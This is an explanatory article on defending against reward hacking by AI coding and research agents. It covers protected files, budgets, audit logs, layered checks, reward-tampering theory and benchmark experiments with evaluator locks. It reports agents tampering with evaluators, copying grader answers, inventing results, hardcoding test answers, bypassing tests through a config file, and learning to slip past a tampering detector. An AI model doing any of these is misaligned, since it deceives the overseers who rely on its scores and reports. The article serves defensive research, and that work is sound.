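# Protected files, budgets, audit logs and layered success criteria as defences against reward hacking by AI agents

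## How AI agents are scored and four ways to constrain them

An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps through tools such as a command line and a file editor. Companies and researchers give agents jobs that take many steps, such as fixing a bug, making a program faster, or training a small model and then looking for ways to train a better one. An agent can make a hundred attempts at such a job overnight, and few people want to read them all, so a program scores each attempt and the score determines which ones to keep.

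The agent's workspace is the set of files and programs it can reach while it works. The harness is the software that runs the agent, enforces its limits and collects its output. The evaluator is the code, tests or second model that turns this output into a score.

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting how the evaluator measures success instead of doing the intended task. An agent that tries the task honestly and fails has not reward hacked. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking from specification gaming, a broader term for any behaviour that meets the letter of an objective but misses its purpose. The word "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, where the score feeds back into a model's training, but an agent can also reward hack outside training because it is following instructions to improve a number.

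Developers can constrain an agent by protecting some files from change, limiting its time and other resources, recording what it does, and requiring a result to pass several different checks. Protecting files is an old idea. In the early 1980s Eurisko, a program that evolved its own rules of thumb, gave its highest rating to a rule that did nothing but claim credit for the successes of other rules. The programmers then moved part of the code to a section the rules could not modify.

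### Autoresearch: one file, one number, five minutes

Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) is small enough to show all of this at once. Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published it in March 2026. In this setup, an agent improves the training script of a small language model on a single graphics processor. There are three main files. `prepare.py` contains the data preparation, fixed constants and evaluation function. `train.py` contains the model, optimizer and training loop, and is the only file the agent should edit. `program.md`, which the human edits, contains the agent's instructions in plain English.

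*karpathy/autoresearch Reference Guide* (2026) walks through the code as it stood on 28 March 2026. In each loop, the agent changes `train.py` to try one idea and commits the change to git, a system that stores successive versions of files. It then runs the script, reads the score and memory use, and adds a row to a results log. The agent keeps the change if the score improved; otherwise it reverts the change and tries something else. Karpathy expects about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred in a night.

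The score, `val_bpb`, stands for validation bits per byte. It measures how well the trained model predicts a fixed body of text that it did not train on:

$$\text{val\_bpb} = \frac{\text{total cross-entropy loss in nats}}{\ln 2 \times \text{total bytes of text}}$$

Cross-entropy loss penalises a model for assigning low probability to the text that comes next, so lower is better. Dividing the loss by ln 2 converts it from natural units to bits. Dividing by bytes is already a small defence against reward hacking. Models read text in chunks called tokens, and someone could lower a per-token average by cutting the text into shorter, easier tokens, without improving the predictions.

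Karpathy's reasons for the other limits are more about running good experiments than preventing cheating. A single editable file keeps the changes reviewable. A fixed five-minute run makes experiments comparable even if the agent changes the model's size, though results from different machines are not comparable. Fortune (2026) reported that he extended the idea beyond small language models to "*any* metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate", and many such metrics are easier to game than bits per byte.

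### Why the score is within reach

An agent that writes code has to run it to find out whether it works, so developers tend to put the tests where the agent can run them. Thaman points out that SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark built from real software issues, has test files in a workspace that the agent can read. Locking those files against changes blocks only one way to cheat. The agent's code and the evaluator often run inside the same program, where the agent's code can alter the evaluator in memory. The harness also often gets the result from a line of text or a file that the agent's own code writes.

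This last weakness is built into Autoresearch. The evaluation function is in `prepare.py`, but `train.py`, which the agent rewrites a hundred times a night, calls it and prints the score used to decide whether to keep each change.

### What each constraint takes away

Protecting the evaluator's file prevents the agent from rewriting it. The agent may still be able to read the file and to interfere with any step between the evaluator and the recorded score.

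A resource budget prevents an agent from improving its score just by using more resources. A model trained for fifty minutes will usually beat the same model trained for five, whether or not the idea under test helps. A budget can also cap the number of scored attempts, which matters because the best of many noisy results looks better than it is. Autoresearch limits the length of each experiment but not the number of experiments, so the agent can keep testing against the same validation text indefinitely. An early run kept, as an improvement, a change of the random seed (the arbitrary number that sets a run's chance elements) from 42 to 137. The change broke no rule about files or time, but it is hard to call it a discovery about training.

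Audit logs expose exploits but do not prevent them. They help only if a person or program reads them and throws out the bad runs. An audit log must be kept by the harness, so the results log in autoresearch, which the agent writes about its own work, does not qualify.

Layered success criteria take away the power of any single number to settle the matter. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) gives the simplest version in formal terms. The agent starts from material $\mathcal{M}_0$, typically a codebase, and produces a modified version $\mathcal{M}'$. One evaluator returns a score $S_{\text{dev}}$ that the agent may consult as often as it likes during the search. A held-out evaluator, which pursues the same objective on different evidence, returns $S_{\text{test}}$. With higher scores better, a gain in $S_{\text{dev}}$ counts as success only if it carries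 over, that is, only if

$$S_{\text{test}}(\mathcal{M}') > S_{\text{test}}(\mathcal{M}_0).$$

Showing an agent several metrics constrains it less than requiring it to meet them. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes a twelve-week campaign to improve a retrieval system with this kind of loop. Showing the agent secondary metrics, explaining why each one mattered to users, and having a human check the work between runs all reduced its fixation on the main metric. But the agent still had a single target to optimize, and these measures neither eliminated the fixation nor allowed the system to run without supervision.

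### Stated, enforced and checked rules

A prompt can state the rule "Do not edit the evaluator", the harness can enforce it, or someone can check after the run that the agent followed it. Stating the rule protects the evaluator only as far as the agent follows it. Enforcement works whatever the agent does, provided it has no gaps the agent can exploit. Checking does not prevent a violation, but it allows the result to be rejected afterwards, for instance if the evaluator's hash, a short fingerprint of the file's contents, differs from the one the harness stored at the start.

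In autoresearch, nearly all the limits are stated.

| Limit | Where it sits | What holds the agent to it |
|---|---|---|
| Edit only `train.py` | `program.md` | Instruction |
| Leave `prepare.py` and the evaluation alone | `program.md` | Instruction |
| Train for five minutes | Value in `prepare.py`, stopping code in `train.py` | Code in the file the agent edits |
| Report the score from the fixed evaluation function | Function in `prepare.py`, call and printout in `train.py` | Code in the file the agent edits |
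| Log every run, keep only improvements | `program.md` | Instruction |

An agent could train past the time limit without touching any file that the instructions put off limits. The 300-second constant is in the fixed file, `prepare.py`, but the loop that compares the elapsed time with that constant and stops training is in `train.py`, which the agent may edit. Only convention makes `prepare.py` read-only. According to the study notes *karpathy/autoresearch*, nothing technical prevents the agent from removing the time budget or altering the evaluation function. Karpathy also advises users to "disable all permissions" when they start the agent, presumably meaning the prompts where a coding agent stops to ask for approval. Users can add a sandbox or file permissions themselves, but the repository's three files supply neither.

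According to the same study notes, the prompt was enough to constrain the agent, at least in this setup with Anthropic's model Claude. Meiklejohn takes the opposite view in *The Safeguards Have to Run*. After running his own automated research program, he argues that an instruction can describe a safeguard but cannot enforce it. Both can be right about their own cases, but a well-behaved run is evidence about only one agent on one task. It gives little assurance about the next model or a metric that is harder to improve honestly.

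*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes a similar loop that closes this gap. An evaluator outside the code that the agents edit measures every run. For an image-classification task, the harness times the run from the shell that launches it and rejects any trial below a set accuracy. For a small language model, a protected program extracts the score, and an audit checks for edits to that program or the evaluator. An agent therefore gains nothing by printing a better score or reporting a false running time. Like most serious harnesses, this one enforces some rules and checks others. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, the evaluator is read-only and the agent works under a time budget, but the instructions to score its work repeatedly and log each attempt appear only in the prompt.

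### Six kinds of exploitation

Thaman's benchmark supplies a useful division of reward hacking into six kinds. One run can show several of them.

Evaluator tampering changes the code or state that computes or reports the score. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a practical guide to research with AI agents, records a mild case in which an agent changed the number of evaluation samples to "speed up evaluation" and its results happened to improve. Karpathy recommends a very similar change, evaluating on less text, to users with small computers. A person can sensibly do this before the first experiment, but if an agent does it between two experiments, their scores are no longer comparable. Protected files and scoring outside the workspace are the most direct defences against evaluator tampering.

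Leakage is the use of answers or test data that the agent was not meant to use. In one of Thaman's examples, an agent had to search a large service log for certain entries, but found the grader's precomputed answers in a file and copied them. Write protection does not prevent this, because the agent only needs to read the file. The remedy is to keep such files out of the workspace, and a log of file reads will show whether the agent opened any that were left there.

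Other agents skip steps. An agent asked to train and evaluate a model may invent plausible accuracy figures and submit them with an empty model file. A checker that looks only for the right files and fields will accept the submission. Layered criteria help if one layer recomputes the figures from the model, and an audit log would show that no training command ran.

Gaming of formats and proxies exploits the gap between what the evaluator reads and what the developer cares about. For example, a program that reports its own running time can report a falsely short one. The harness has to measure the time itself, and a second criterion that measures something else makes the trick harder to repeat.

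*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of special-casing, which means writing a solution that passes the known checks but fails the general task. The paper describes an autoresearch loop built around a real product problem, finding which verses of the Quran appear in a noisy speech transcript. The scoring script was read-only, and the agents could edit only their own solution. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code each ran three times. Codex reached an average error score of 0.007, against 0.078 for Claude Code, largely by writing the answers for individual recordings into its code. Its three solutions contained 39, 19 and 41 literal verse numbers, and Claude Code's contained none. Making the scoring script read-only protected it from tampering, but Codex could special-case its solutions without editing the script.

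A held-out test, which the agent never sees, can be used against special-casing. Askarbekuly and colleagues added one in a second study, and the memorization disappeared. But they also stopped showing the agents the expected answers in failure reports, told them that a hidden test existed, and isolated the runs from one another, so the effect of the held-out test can't be separated from the effects of these other changes.

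The last kind is disrupting the evaluator by crashing it, exhausting its memory or making it time out. This works only if the harness treats a missing verdict as a pass. GenProg, an early program for automatic bug repair, deleted the file of expected outputs that a test compared against, and the test then reported success. The fix is to count every missing or broken verdict as a failure. Resource budgets keep a runaway process from crashing the evaluator.

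### Four measures of a defence

The exploit rate is the share of runs in which the agent reward hacked. It depends on how a study defines reward hacking and which exploits its detector can catch, so rates from different studies are seldom directly comparable. Any exploit the detector misses is counted as good behaviour.

An easy way to get a low exploit rate is to make the task impossible to finish. The honest success rate guards against this by measuring the share of all runs that complete the intended task without an exploit. An ordinary success rate can mislead because a copied answer may well be correct. Thaman therefore scores correctness and exploitation separately, and a run can count as both correct and an exploit.

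False accusations are honest runs that a detector flags as reward hacking. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and found 3 false positives, all borderline cases in which the agent had listed a directory but not used what it found. So 6% of the flags he checked were wrong, but this rate can differ greatly from the share of honest runs that a detector flags. Suppose 20 runs in 1,000 involve reward hacking, and a detector catches all 20 but also flags 1% of the honest ones. It produces about 10 false accusations, so a third of its flags are wrong.

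Whether anyone keeps a defence switched on depends on how much running time it adds. If the harness retrained every autoresearch candidate in a clean workspace to confirm its score, a five-minute experiment would take ten minutes, halving the rate from twelve an hour to six. Retraining only for changes the agent proposes to keep would take less time, but perhaps not much less, since the agents in the first study by Askarbekuly and colleagues kept 89 of 106 changes. Timing the run from outside or comparing a file's hash adds almost no time.

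## What theory says constraints can and cannot guarantee

### Eurisko inside and outside its own code

Douglas Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983) why he ended up protecting part of the code of his program Eurisko. One rule, labelled H59, claimed credit for other rules' successes by adding its own name as a discoverer whenever a highly rated conjecture appeared.

Lenat could not easily protect Eurisko from its own rules by ordinary means, because the rules had full access to its code and therefore to any safeguard he might add. The same reasoning applies to any harness that runs with the same permissions as its agent.

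Eurisko was just as good at exploiting rules it could not change. Lenat entered it in a national wargame tournament in which players designed fleets under more than a hundred pages of rules. Under one rule, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, for instance from 370 to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit made no difference. It won in 1981. The organizers then changed the rules, which nullified most of the fleet's odd features, but Eurisko found new loopholes and won again in 1982.

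Lenat wanted to win the tournament, so this was not reward hacking. But he thought that little of what Eurisko found would apply to real naval design. If the goal had been to design real fleets, the winning entries would have failed despite their high scores, and write-protecting the rulebook would not have prevented that.

### Tampering with a reward and gaming it

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, give this contrast a formal shape. A reward function is a program that turns information about the state of the world into a number. Let $S_t$ be the state at time $t$, $\Theta_t$ the settings of the reward function actually running at that time, and $\Theta_*$ the settings the designer intended. The observed and intended rewards are then

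$$R_t = R(S_t;\Theta_t), \qquad R_t^* = R(S_t;\Theta_*).$$

An agent tampers with the reward function if it changes $\Theta_t$, or the feedback that trains it, in a way the designer assumed would not happen. It tampers with the function's input if it falsifies the information that goes in. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that uses a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination. An agent can also game a badly specified reward function without tampering, by reaching states that the function wrongly rates highly.

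For a coding agent, rewriting the evaluator's formula is tampering with the function. Sending the evaluator a falsely short runtime is tampering with the input. Writing verse numbers into solutions, as Codex did, is plain gaming. Making the evaluator's file read-only guards against only the first of these.

The line between tampering and gaming is not perfectly sharp. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) point out in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that a reward function could in principle penalize all tampering if its input state included the effects of tampering. Failing to penalize a form of tampering would then be another specification error, and the designer would have to foresee every form to avoid such errors.

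Everitt and colleagues look for agents that have no reason to tamper even when they can. Their running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area, though the designer wants only diamonds. Two tiles determine whether each rock and each diamond counts as +1 or −1, and standing on a tile flips its value. The initial settings reward rocks by mistake, but a visit to the user corrects them. An ordinary agent that plans optimally sets both values to +1 and pushes everything into the goal area.

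One remedy is to have the agent judge its plans by its current reward function. At time $k$, it maximizes $\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_k)$ instead of $\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_t)$, where both sums run over future times. Flipping a tile no longer improves the total, because the future settings don't appear in it. But if the agent takes into account that different settings would change its later behaviour, it has a reason to keep the current ones, so it avoids the user and goes on gathering rocks. To prevent this, the agent has to plan as if its current reward function would guide all its later actions. It then doesn't avoid the user, and it gathers diamonds as intended.

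This result assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions and that rewards depend only on the state. It does not address how to specify a good reward. Everitt and colleagues do not expect the more obvious defence, isolating or encrypting the reward process, to work indefinitely as agents become more capable.

### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes another way to remove the incentive to tamper. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent takes an action and receives a score for that same action, so training makes an action more likely if it raises the score by corrupting it. Decoupled approval breaks this link by scoring one action while the agent performs another.

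In state $s$, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, meaning the rule that gives the probability of each action. It performs action $a$ and asks a supervisor about action $k$. The supervisor's approval, $\delta(s,k)$, is a judgement of how good $k$ would be, including its long-term consequences. Performing $a$ leads to a new state $s'$, in which the feedback may be corrupted by an amount $c_{s'}$, so the agent receives

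$$\tilde d = \delta(s,k) + c_{s'}.$$

Training then makes $k$ more or less likely according to $\tilde d$. The corruption depends on $a$, and the agent drew $a$ independently of $k$, so on average every possible query gets the same bonus. A bonus that goes to everything favours nothing. In the mathematics of the update, the corruption contributes

$$\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)] = \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)] = 0,$$

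where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\theta$ its adjustable parameters. The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all the actions always sum to one.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The simulation stored the feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push or throw. They counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than a fixed threshold.

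| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

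Most of the improvement came from switching to approval, before any decoupling. An agent that maximizes approval one action at a time has no reason to seek out the blocks, though it still tampered when it came across them on its way to the apples. Decoupling then cut the remaining tampering by half or more. The 6% in the bottom row suggests that some disturbance of the blocks is accidental, since that agent gained nothing from it.

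The guarantee requires approval to be accurate. In the experiment, approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, whereas a human supervisor would have to judge actions the agent never carried out. The guarantee also requires the corruption to be the same whichever action the query is about. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings, because it rules out "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the score specifically for queries about themselves. H59 is an example, since it inflated its own rating rather than every rule's. Another is a program that makes the evaluator pass only that program.

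Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because no method can learn from feedback that an agent's actions can corrupt arbitrarily, for example by always replacing it with a constant. Decoupled approval is also a training method, so it does not constrain a finished model running in a loop like autoresearch.

### When a proxy is safe to optimize

Suppose that tampering is impossible. The score is still a proxy, a stand-in for what the developer wants. Skalse and colleagues ask when raising a proxy can never lower the true reward. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the expected true reward of a policy $\pi$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for its expected proxy reward. The two reward functions are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

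$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy reward and the true reward are unhackable if a change that improves the proxy never lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each room is truly worth 1, a proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Ignoring differences in the rooms' value can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts clean rooms is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen, although they are worth less.

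The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that the agent can adjust its action probabilities a little in every direction without leaving the set. On such a set, a proxy reward and the true reward are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

The reason is that expected reward is linear. For any reward function $\mathcal{R}$,

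$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \mathcal{R}(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later times counting for less. Think of each policy as a point whose coordinates are these counts. Each reward function then has a direction in which it rises fastest. Unless the two directions coincide, some small step goes up on the proxy and down on the true reward, and an open set leaves room to take that step. It doesn't help to consider only policies that score nearly the best on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. Those sets contain open sets too.

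Restricting the agent to a finite set of policies changes the result. If at least two of them behave differently, every true reward function has some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. Removing policies can also make a particular proxy unhackable. For the robot with three equally valuable rooms and a proxy that counts only the attic, the proxy and the true reward conflict only in how they rank cleaning only the attic against cleaning the bedroom and kitchen. Forbidding the robot from cleaning only the attic therefore makes the proxy unhackable. Protecting a file works the same way, by removing the policies that score well by editing it.

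But the same ban does not help with the robot whose kitchen is worth 3. In that case, the proxy and the true reward conflict over whether to clean the attic and bedroom or only the kitchen, and the ban still allows both options. The ban also fails for the original proxy if the robot may choose at random. Suppose it flips a coin to decide whether to clean the attic and bedroom or nothing. Its average proxy score is 0.5 and its average true reward is 1. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen has a proxy score of 0 and a true reward of 2, so the proxy is hackable again.

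The theorem about finite sets guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but it doesn't guarantee that the developer has found it. A coding agent in a tight sandbox can still write an enormous number of programs, including ones that special-case the tests.

I wouldn't read the main theorem as a prediction that every agent will reward hack, and Skalse and colleagues don't either. They concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because a single conflicting pair of policies makes a proxy hackable even if no realistic search would find it. Their example is a dishwashing robot that solves climate change instead of washing dishes. This policy would have a high true reward and a low proxy reward, but the robot is very unlikely to discover it. The results also cover only finite environments where the reward depends only on the current step. They conclude that, in practice, developers have to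 limit either the possible policies or the amount of optimization.

### The arithmetic of layered checks

Layered success criteria limit which results count. Suppose a harness runs three checks, each of which misses 20% of hacks. If the misses are independent, the share of hacks that pass all three is

$$0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.008,$$

or 0.8%. If the checks share a blind spot, so that they all miss the same hacks, 20% pass and the second and third checks add nothing.

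Even a partial overlap matters a lot. Say that 10% of hacks are invisible to all three checks, and that the checks miss the remaining hacks independently, often enough to bring each one's overall miss rate to 20%. Then each check misses one in nine of the remaining hacks, and the share that passes is

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^3 \approx 0.101.$$

The shared blind spot accounts for nearly all of the 10.1%, so a fourth check of the same kind would lower the figure only to 10.0%.

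Each check also rejects some honest work. If each one independently rejects 5% of honest results, $0.95^3$, or about 86%, pass three checks, and about 81% pass four. In the example with the overlap, the fourth check rejects about four more of every hundred honest results and catches almost no extra hacks. It is better to add a check that fails for different reasons. If three tests read the same results file, an agent that can write to that file can fool all three, but a clock outside the workspace doesn't depend on the file.

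These figures are for a single hack, and the risk grows with the number of attempts. Even with fully independent misses, an agent that tries 100 different hacks, each with a 0.8% chance of getting through, has about a 55% chance of succeeding at least once.

The miss rate itself can also change once an agent optimizes against the check. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to detect tampering in their apple world. It missed none of the episodes with tampering when tested on an ordinary held-out agent. They then trained a new agent with a penalty whenever the detector's score indicated possible tampering, and ended the episode if the score passed a cut-off. The new agent eventually learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the cut-off. A miss rate measured on earlier hacks is therefore a poor guide to how well a check will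 work against an agent trained on the check's output.

### How repeated scoring inflates a result

An agent can get a misleadingly high score without any hack at all, just by trying often enough. Take $n$ labels, each decided by a fair coin, so that there is nothing to learn. An agent submits $k$ random guesses at the whole list and keeps the best one. Each guess has an expected accuracy of 1/2, but the expected accuracy of the best is higher. It is at most

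$$\frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{2n}}.$$

To see why, let $X_i$ be the accuracy of guess $i$ minus 1/2. A standard result called Hoeffding's lemma gives $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda X_i}] \le e^{\lambda^2/(8n)}$ for any $\lambda > 0$. The exponential of the largest $X_i$ is no bigger than the sum of all $k$ exponentials, so

$$e^{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\max_i X_i]} \le k\,e^{\lambda^2/(8n)}, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \mathbb{E}[\max_i X_i] \le \frac{\ln k}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda}{8n}.$$

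Choosing $\lambda = \sqrt{8n\ln k}$ makes the right-hand side as small as possible and gives the bound.

With 100 guesses, the bound is about 84% for 20 labels and about 55% for 1,000. If the guesses are independent, the actual expected values are about 77% and 54%. So on a small test, an overnight run can produce what looks like a respectable classifier by chance alone. Experimenters can also give agents a task with no signal, where any score far above chance is suspicious.

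Limiting the number of scored attempts, $k$, helps modestly. The bound on inflation grows with the square root of the logarithm of $k$, so halving the bound means cutting 100 attempts to about 3. Using four times as many labels also halves it.

Limits on the number of attempts matter more when the agent uses earlier scores to construct its next guess. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows that a submitter who makes $k$ attempts on $n$ test examples, combining random guesses according to their scores, can inflate the result by an amount of order $\sqrt{k/n}$, compared with $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$ for guesses fixed in advance. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 multiplies the first expression by 10 and the second by only about 1.4. An agent in an autoresearch loop also sees each score before it decides what to try next, so the bound for guesses fixed in advance doesn't apply to it, even if it isn't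 trying to exploit the test data.

### Revealing less of each score

The alternative to limiting attempts is to limit what the agent learns from each one. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) develops this idea for a holdout, a set of data kept back for validation. If the answers an analyst has received so far can be written in $b$ bits, there are at most $2^b$ possible histories. If the next analysis would mislead with probability at most $\beta$ after any one fixed history, it misleads with probability at most $2^b\beta$ overall. Ten yes-or-no answers allow 1,024 histories, so a one-in-a-million risk becomes at most about one in a thousand. Detailed scores take far more bits than yes-or-no answers, so the bound on the risk rises faster.

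The Thresholdout algorithm limits what an analyst can learn about the holdout data. The analyst can do anything with the training data but can reach the holdout only through the algorithm. For each proposed measurement, Thresholdout compares the averages on the two datasets. If they are close, the analyst learns only that. If they are not, the analyst receives the holdout average with calibrated random noise added. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any single data point can influence the output. The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows no faster than the square of that size.

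Blum and Hardt's Ladder, designed for the public leaderboards of machine-learning competitions, is simpler and closer to what an agent's harness needs. It keeps track of the best score so far. If a new submission beats that score by more than a set margin, the Ladder releases the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old one, which reveals almost nothing. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a margin of 0.01 allows only about a hundred improvements, however many submissions there are.

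With a suitable margin, the Ladder's error is at most of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$ with high probability, even if the submitter bases each submission on all the earlier answers. No method can do better than order $\sqrt{\log k/n}$ in the worst case. The guarantee covers only the best score so far, not every submission's score, but that is usually enough for deciding what to keep.

Blum and Hardt simulated an attack on a leaderboard with 4,000 random labels to compare the Ladder with the method used by the competition host Kaggle, which released every score to five decimal places. Kaggle's method soon gave guesswork a strongly biased score, while the Ladder's bias stayed small. They also reran a real Kaggle competition with 1,785 valid submissions, and the Ladder's rankings were very close to the original ones. This is good evidence that the Ladder does little harm to honest competitors,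 but that competition had little overfitting for it to prevent.

The Ladder hides small improvements. Blum and Hardt's practical version sets the required margin from the variation in the difference between two submissions. If two classifiers disagree on 10% of 1,000 labels, the new one has to be about one percentage point better before the Ladder reports its score. An autoresearch agent would lose many of the small gains it now keeps. Some of those gains would be real, and others would be due to chance, like the one from changing the random seed.

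The protection also weakens if one submitter can use several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of data needed to keep the error within a fixed limit grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Agents that share their results but each have their own Ladder would create the same problem. Blum and Hardt's more conservative option compares every submission with one shared leaderboard.

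Both methods assume that the agent can't reach the holdout or the code that guards it, and that the data are independent samples from one source. They ensure that a solution that scores well on the test data would also score well on fresh data of the same kind. But if the metric rewards the wrong thing, a solution that games it can score just as well on the fresh data.

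## Experiments that lock the evaluator and the tests

To learn what a particular lock achieves, experimenters have to apply it on its own and see which reward hacks still succeed. A benchmark published in March 2026 does this for agents that train machine-learning models. It covers evaluator tampering and one form of leakage (reading held-out data or labels during training).

### Separate locks for the evaluator and the data

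Each run starts in a fresh workspace. The agent changes files by submitting patches, and the harness saves every patch. A logger records which files the agent's code opens. The run ends with a reported score, which the harness compares with a trusted score. In the locked conditions, the trusted score comes from an unmodified copy of the evaluation code. The harness then labels the run based on the patches, the file log and any gap between the two scores.

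A gap between the scores doesn't by itself prove tampering. In control runs with no attack and nothing locked, the scores differed 5.8% of the time with one language model and 3.3% with the other. The detectors labelled these runs inconclusive and flagged none of the control runs as reward hacking, so the false-positive rate was zero. An honest agent with a good reason to edit the evaluation code would be harder to classify.

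The evaluator lock checks the evaluator's hash, and the data lock denies access to the held-out data during training. The harness can apply neither lock, either one, or both. The experimenters ran scripted attacks on the evaluator and on the data under all four conditions to test the worst case.

| What the harness locked | Scripted tampering | Scripted leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Succeeded | Succeeded |
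| Evaluator only | Blocked | Succeeded |
| Held-out data only | Succeeded | Blocked |
| Both | Blocked | Blocked |

The miss rates of layered checks multiply only if each check can catch the same hack. These two locks block different routes, so omitting one leaves its route fully open, however good the other is.

The experimenters also let agents work on the tasks without a script. These agents tried to tamper with the evaluator in about half the runs, but succeeded only in runs without the evaluator lock. The unscripted runs give no evidence about how well the data lock works, because the log recorded no leakage in any condition. The log may also have missed some leakage, since the logger runs inside the agent's process and can miss files that other programs open.

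### How far the result reaches

The 50% tampering rate is pooled, so it could come from agents that each tamper in half their runs or from an even mix of one agent design that always edits the evaluator and another that never does. In the second case, the rate would depend on how many runs the experimenters gave each design, and adding a third design could move it to 33% or 67%. It is therefore safer to read the result as showing that some unscripted agents tamper than as an estimate of how often agents do.

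The zero under the evaluator lock is partly a result of the design, because editing the evaluator in the workspace can't change a score that the harness computes with its own copy. The experiment does confirm that the lock worked as built and that the agents found no other way to change the result. The scripted attacks could not have revealed one, because they did not adapt when a lock stopped them. The benchmark's list of attacks it does not cover includes corrupted training data, manipulation of the metric that leaves the hashes intact, and escapes through the operating system.

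The two language models were also small and old, TinyLlama with 1.1 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 with 7 billion. This could bias the tampering rate in either direction. A stronger agent can more often improve the model honestly, so it has less need to tamper, but it is also better at finding a route that the locks don't cover. Three tasks and a single patch-based interface are not enough to determine which effect is larger.

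Applying both locks added about 2% to the median running time of the passive control runs. With unscripted agents, the evaluator lock and the full lock added 25% to 31%, while the data lock alone added little. The extra time was spent on integrity checks and computing the trusted score. At that rate, a five-minute autoresearch experiment would take a little over six minutes, so there would be time for nine experiments an hour instead of twelve. The slowdown is noticeable, but retraining every candidate from scratch would take much longer.

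### Restoring the tests or scoring somewhere else

Harnesses for coding agents use the same idea in two main ways. A harness can let the agent edit the tests, then restore the originals before scoring. It can also move the agent's changes to a clean environment and score them there with its own copy of the tests. Neither method requires blocking edits to the tests, because the harness doesn't use the agent's version for scoring.

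Restoring only the obvious files leaves an agent other ways to alter the result. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), an analysis of how benchmarks score coding agents, points out that a verdict can also depend on the tests, the tools and files they use, and how the results are reported. If an agent can alter the tools or the reports, correct tests can produce a false result. *FrogNano* (2026), which trains a small coding agent, uses a harness that overwrites only the test files for which it has hidden replacements. This stops edits to those files from affecting the score, but an agent can still change its score by editing other test files.

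*Sandman* (2026), a sandbox service for training agents, extracts the agent's changes, leaves out files that configure the tests, restores the official tests and runs them in a separate environment, which is fresh by default. The service began excluding configuration files after an agent used one to bypass the tests. Before training starts, it also checks that each task's reference solution passes and that an empty solution fails. It rejected two tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, because an empty solution passed them, a flaw that locking the evaluator and tests would not have fixed.

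Restoring files can also cause honest work to fail. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised benchmark of software tasks, found that the original harness could not apply its hidden tests when an agent had edited a supporting file that the tests also changed. Two models, Opus 5 and GLM-5.3, lost 44 runs this way, and none after the harness was repaired. An agent may have good reasons to update a supporting file while fixing a bug, so a harness that treats every conflict as a failure will undercount honest successes.

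When the tests are added to the container also matters. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of senior engineering work, copies in its scoring rubric only after the agent's turn ends, and stops any processes the agent left running before it grades the work. It takes the grade directly from the grader's output rather than from a file the agent could modify, and compares the grader's hash with that of the released version.

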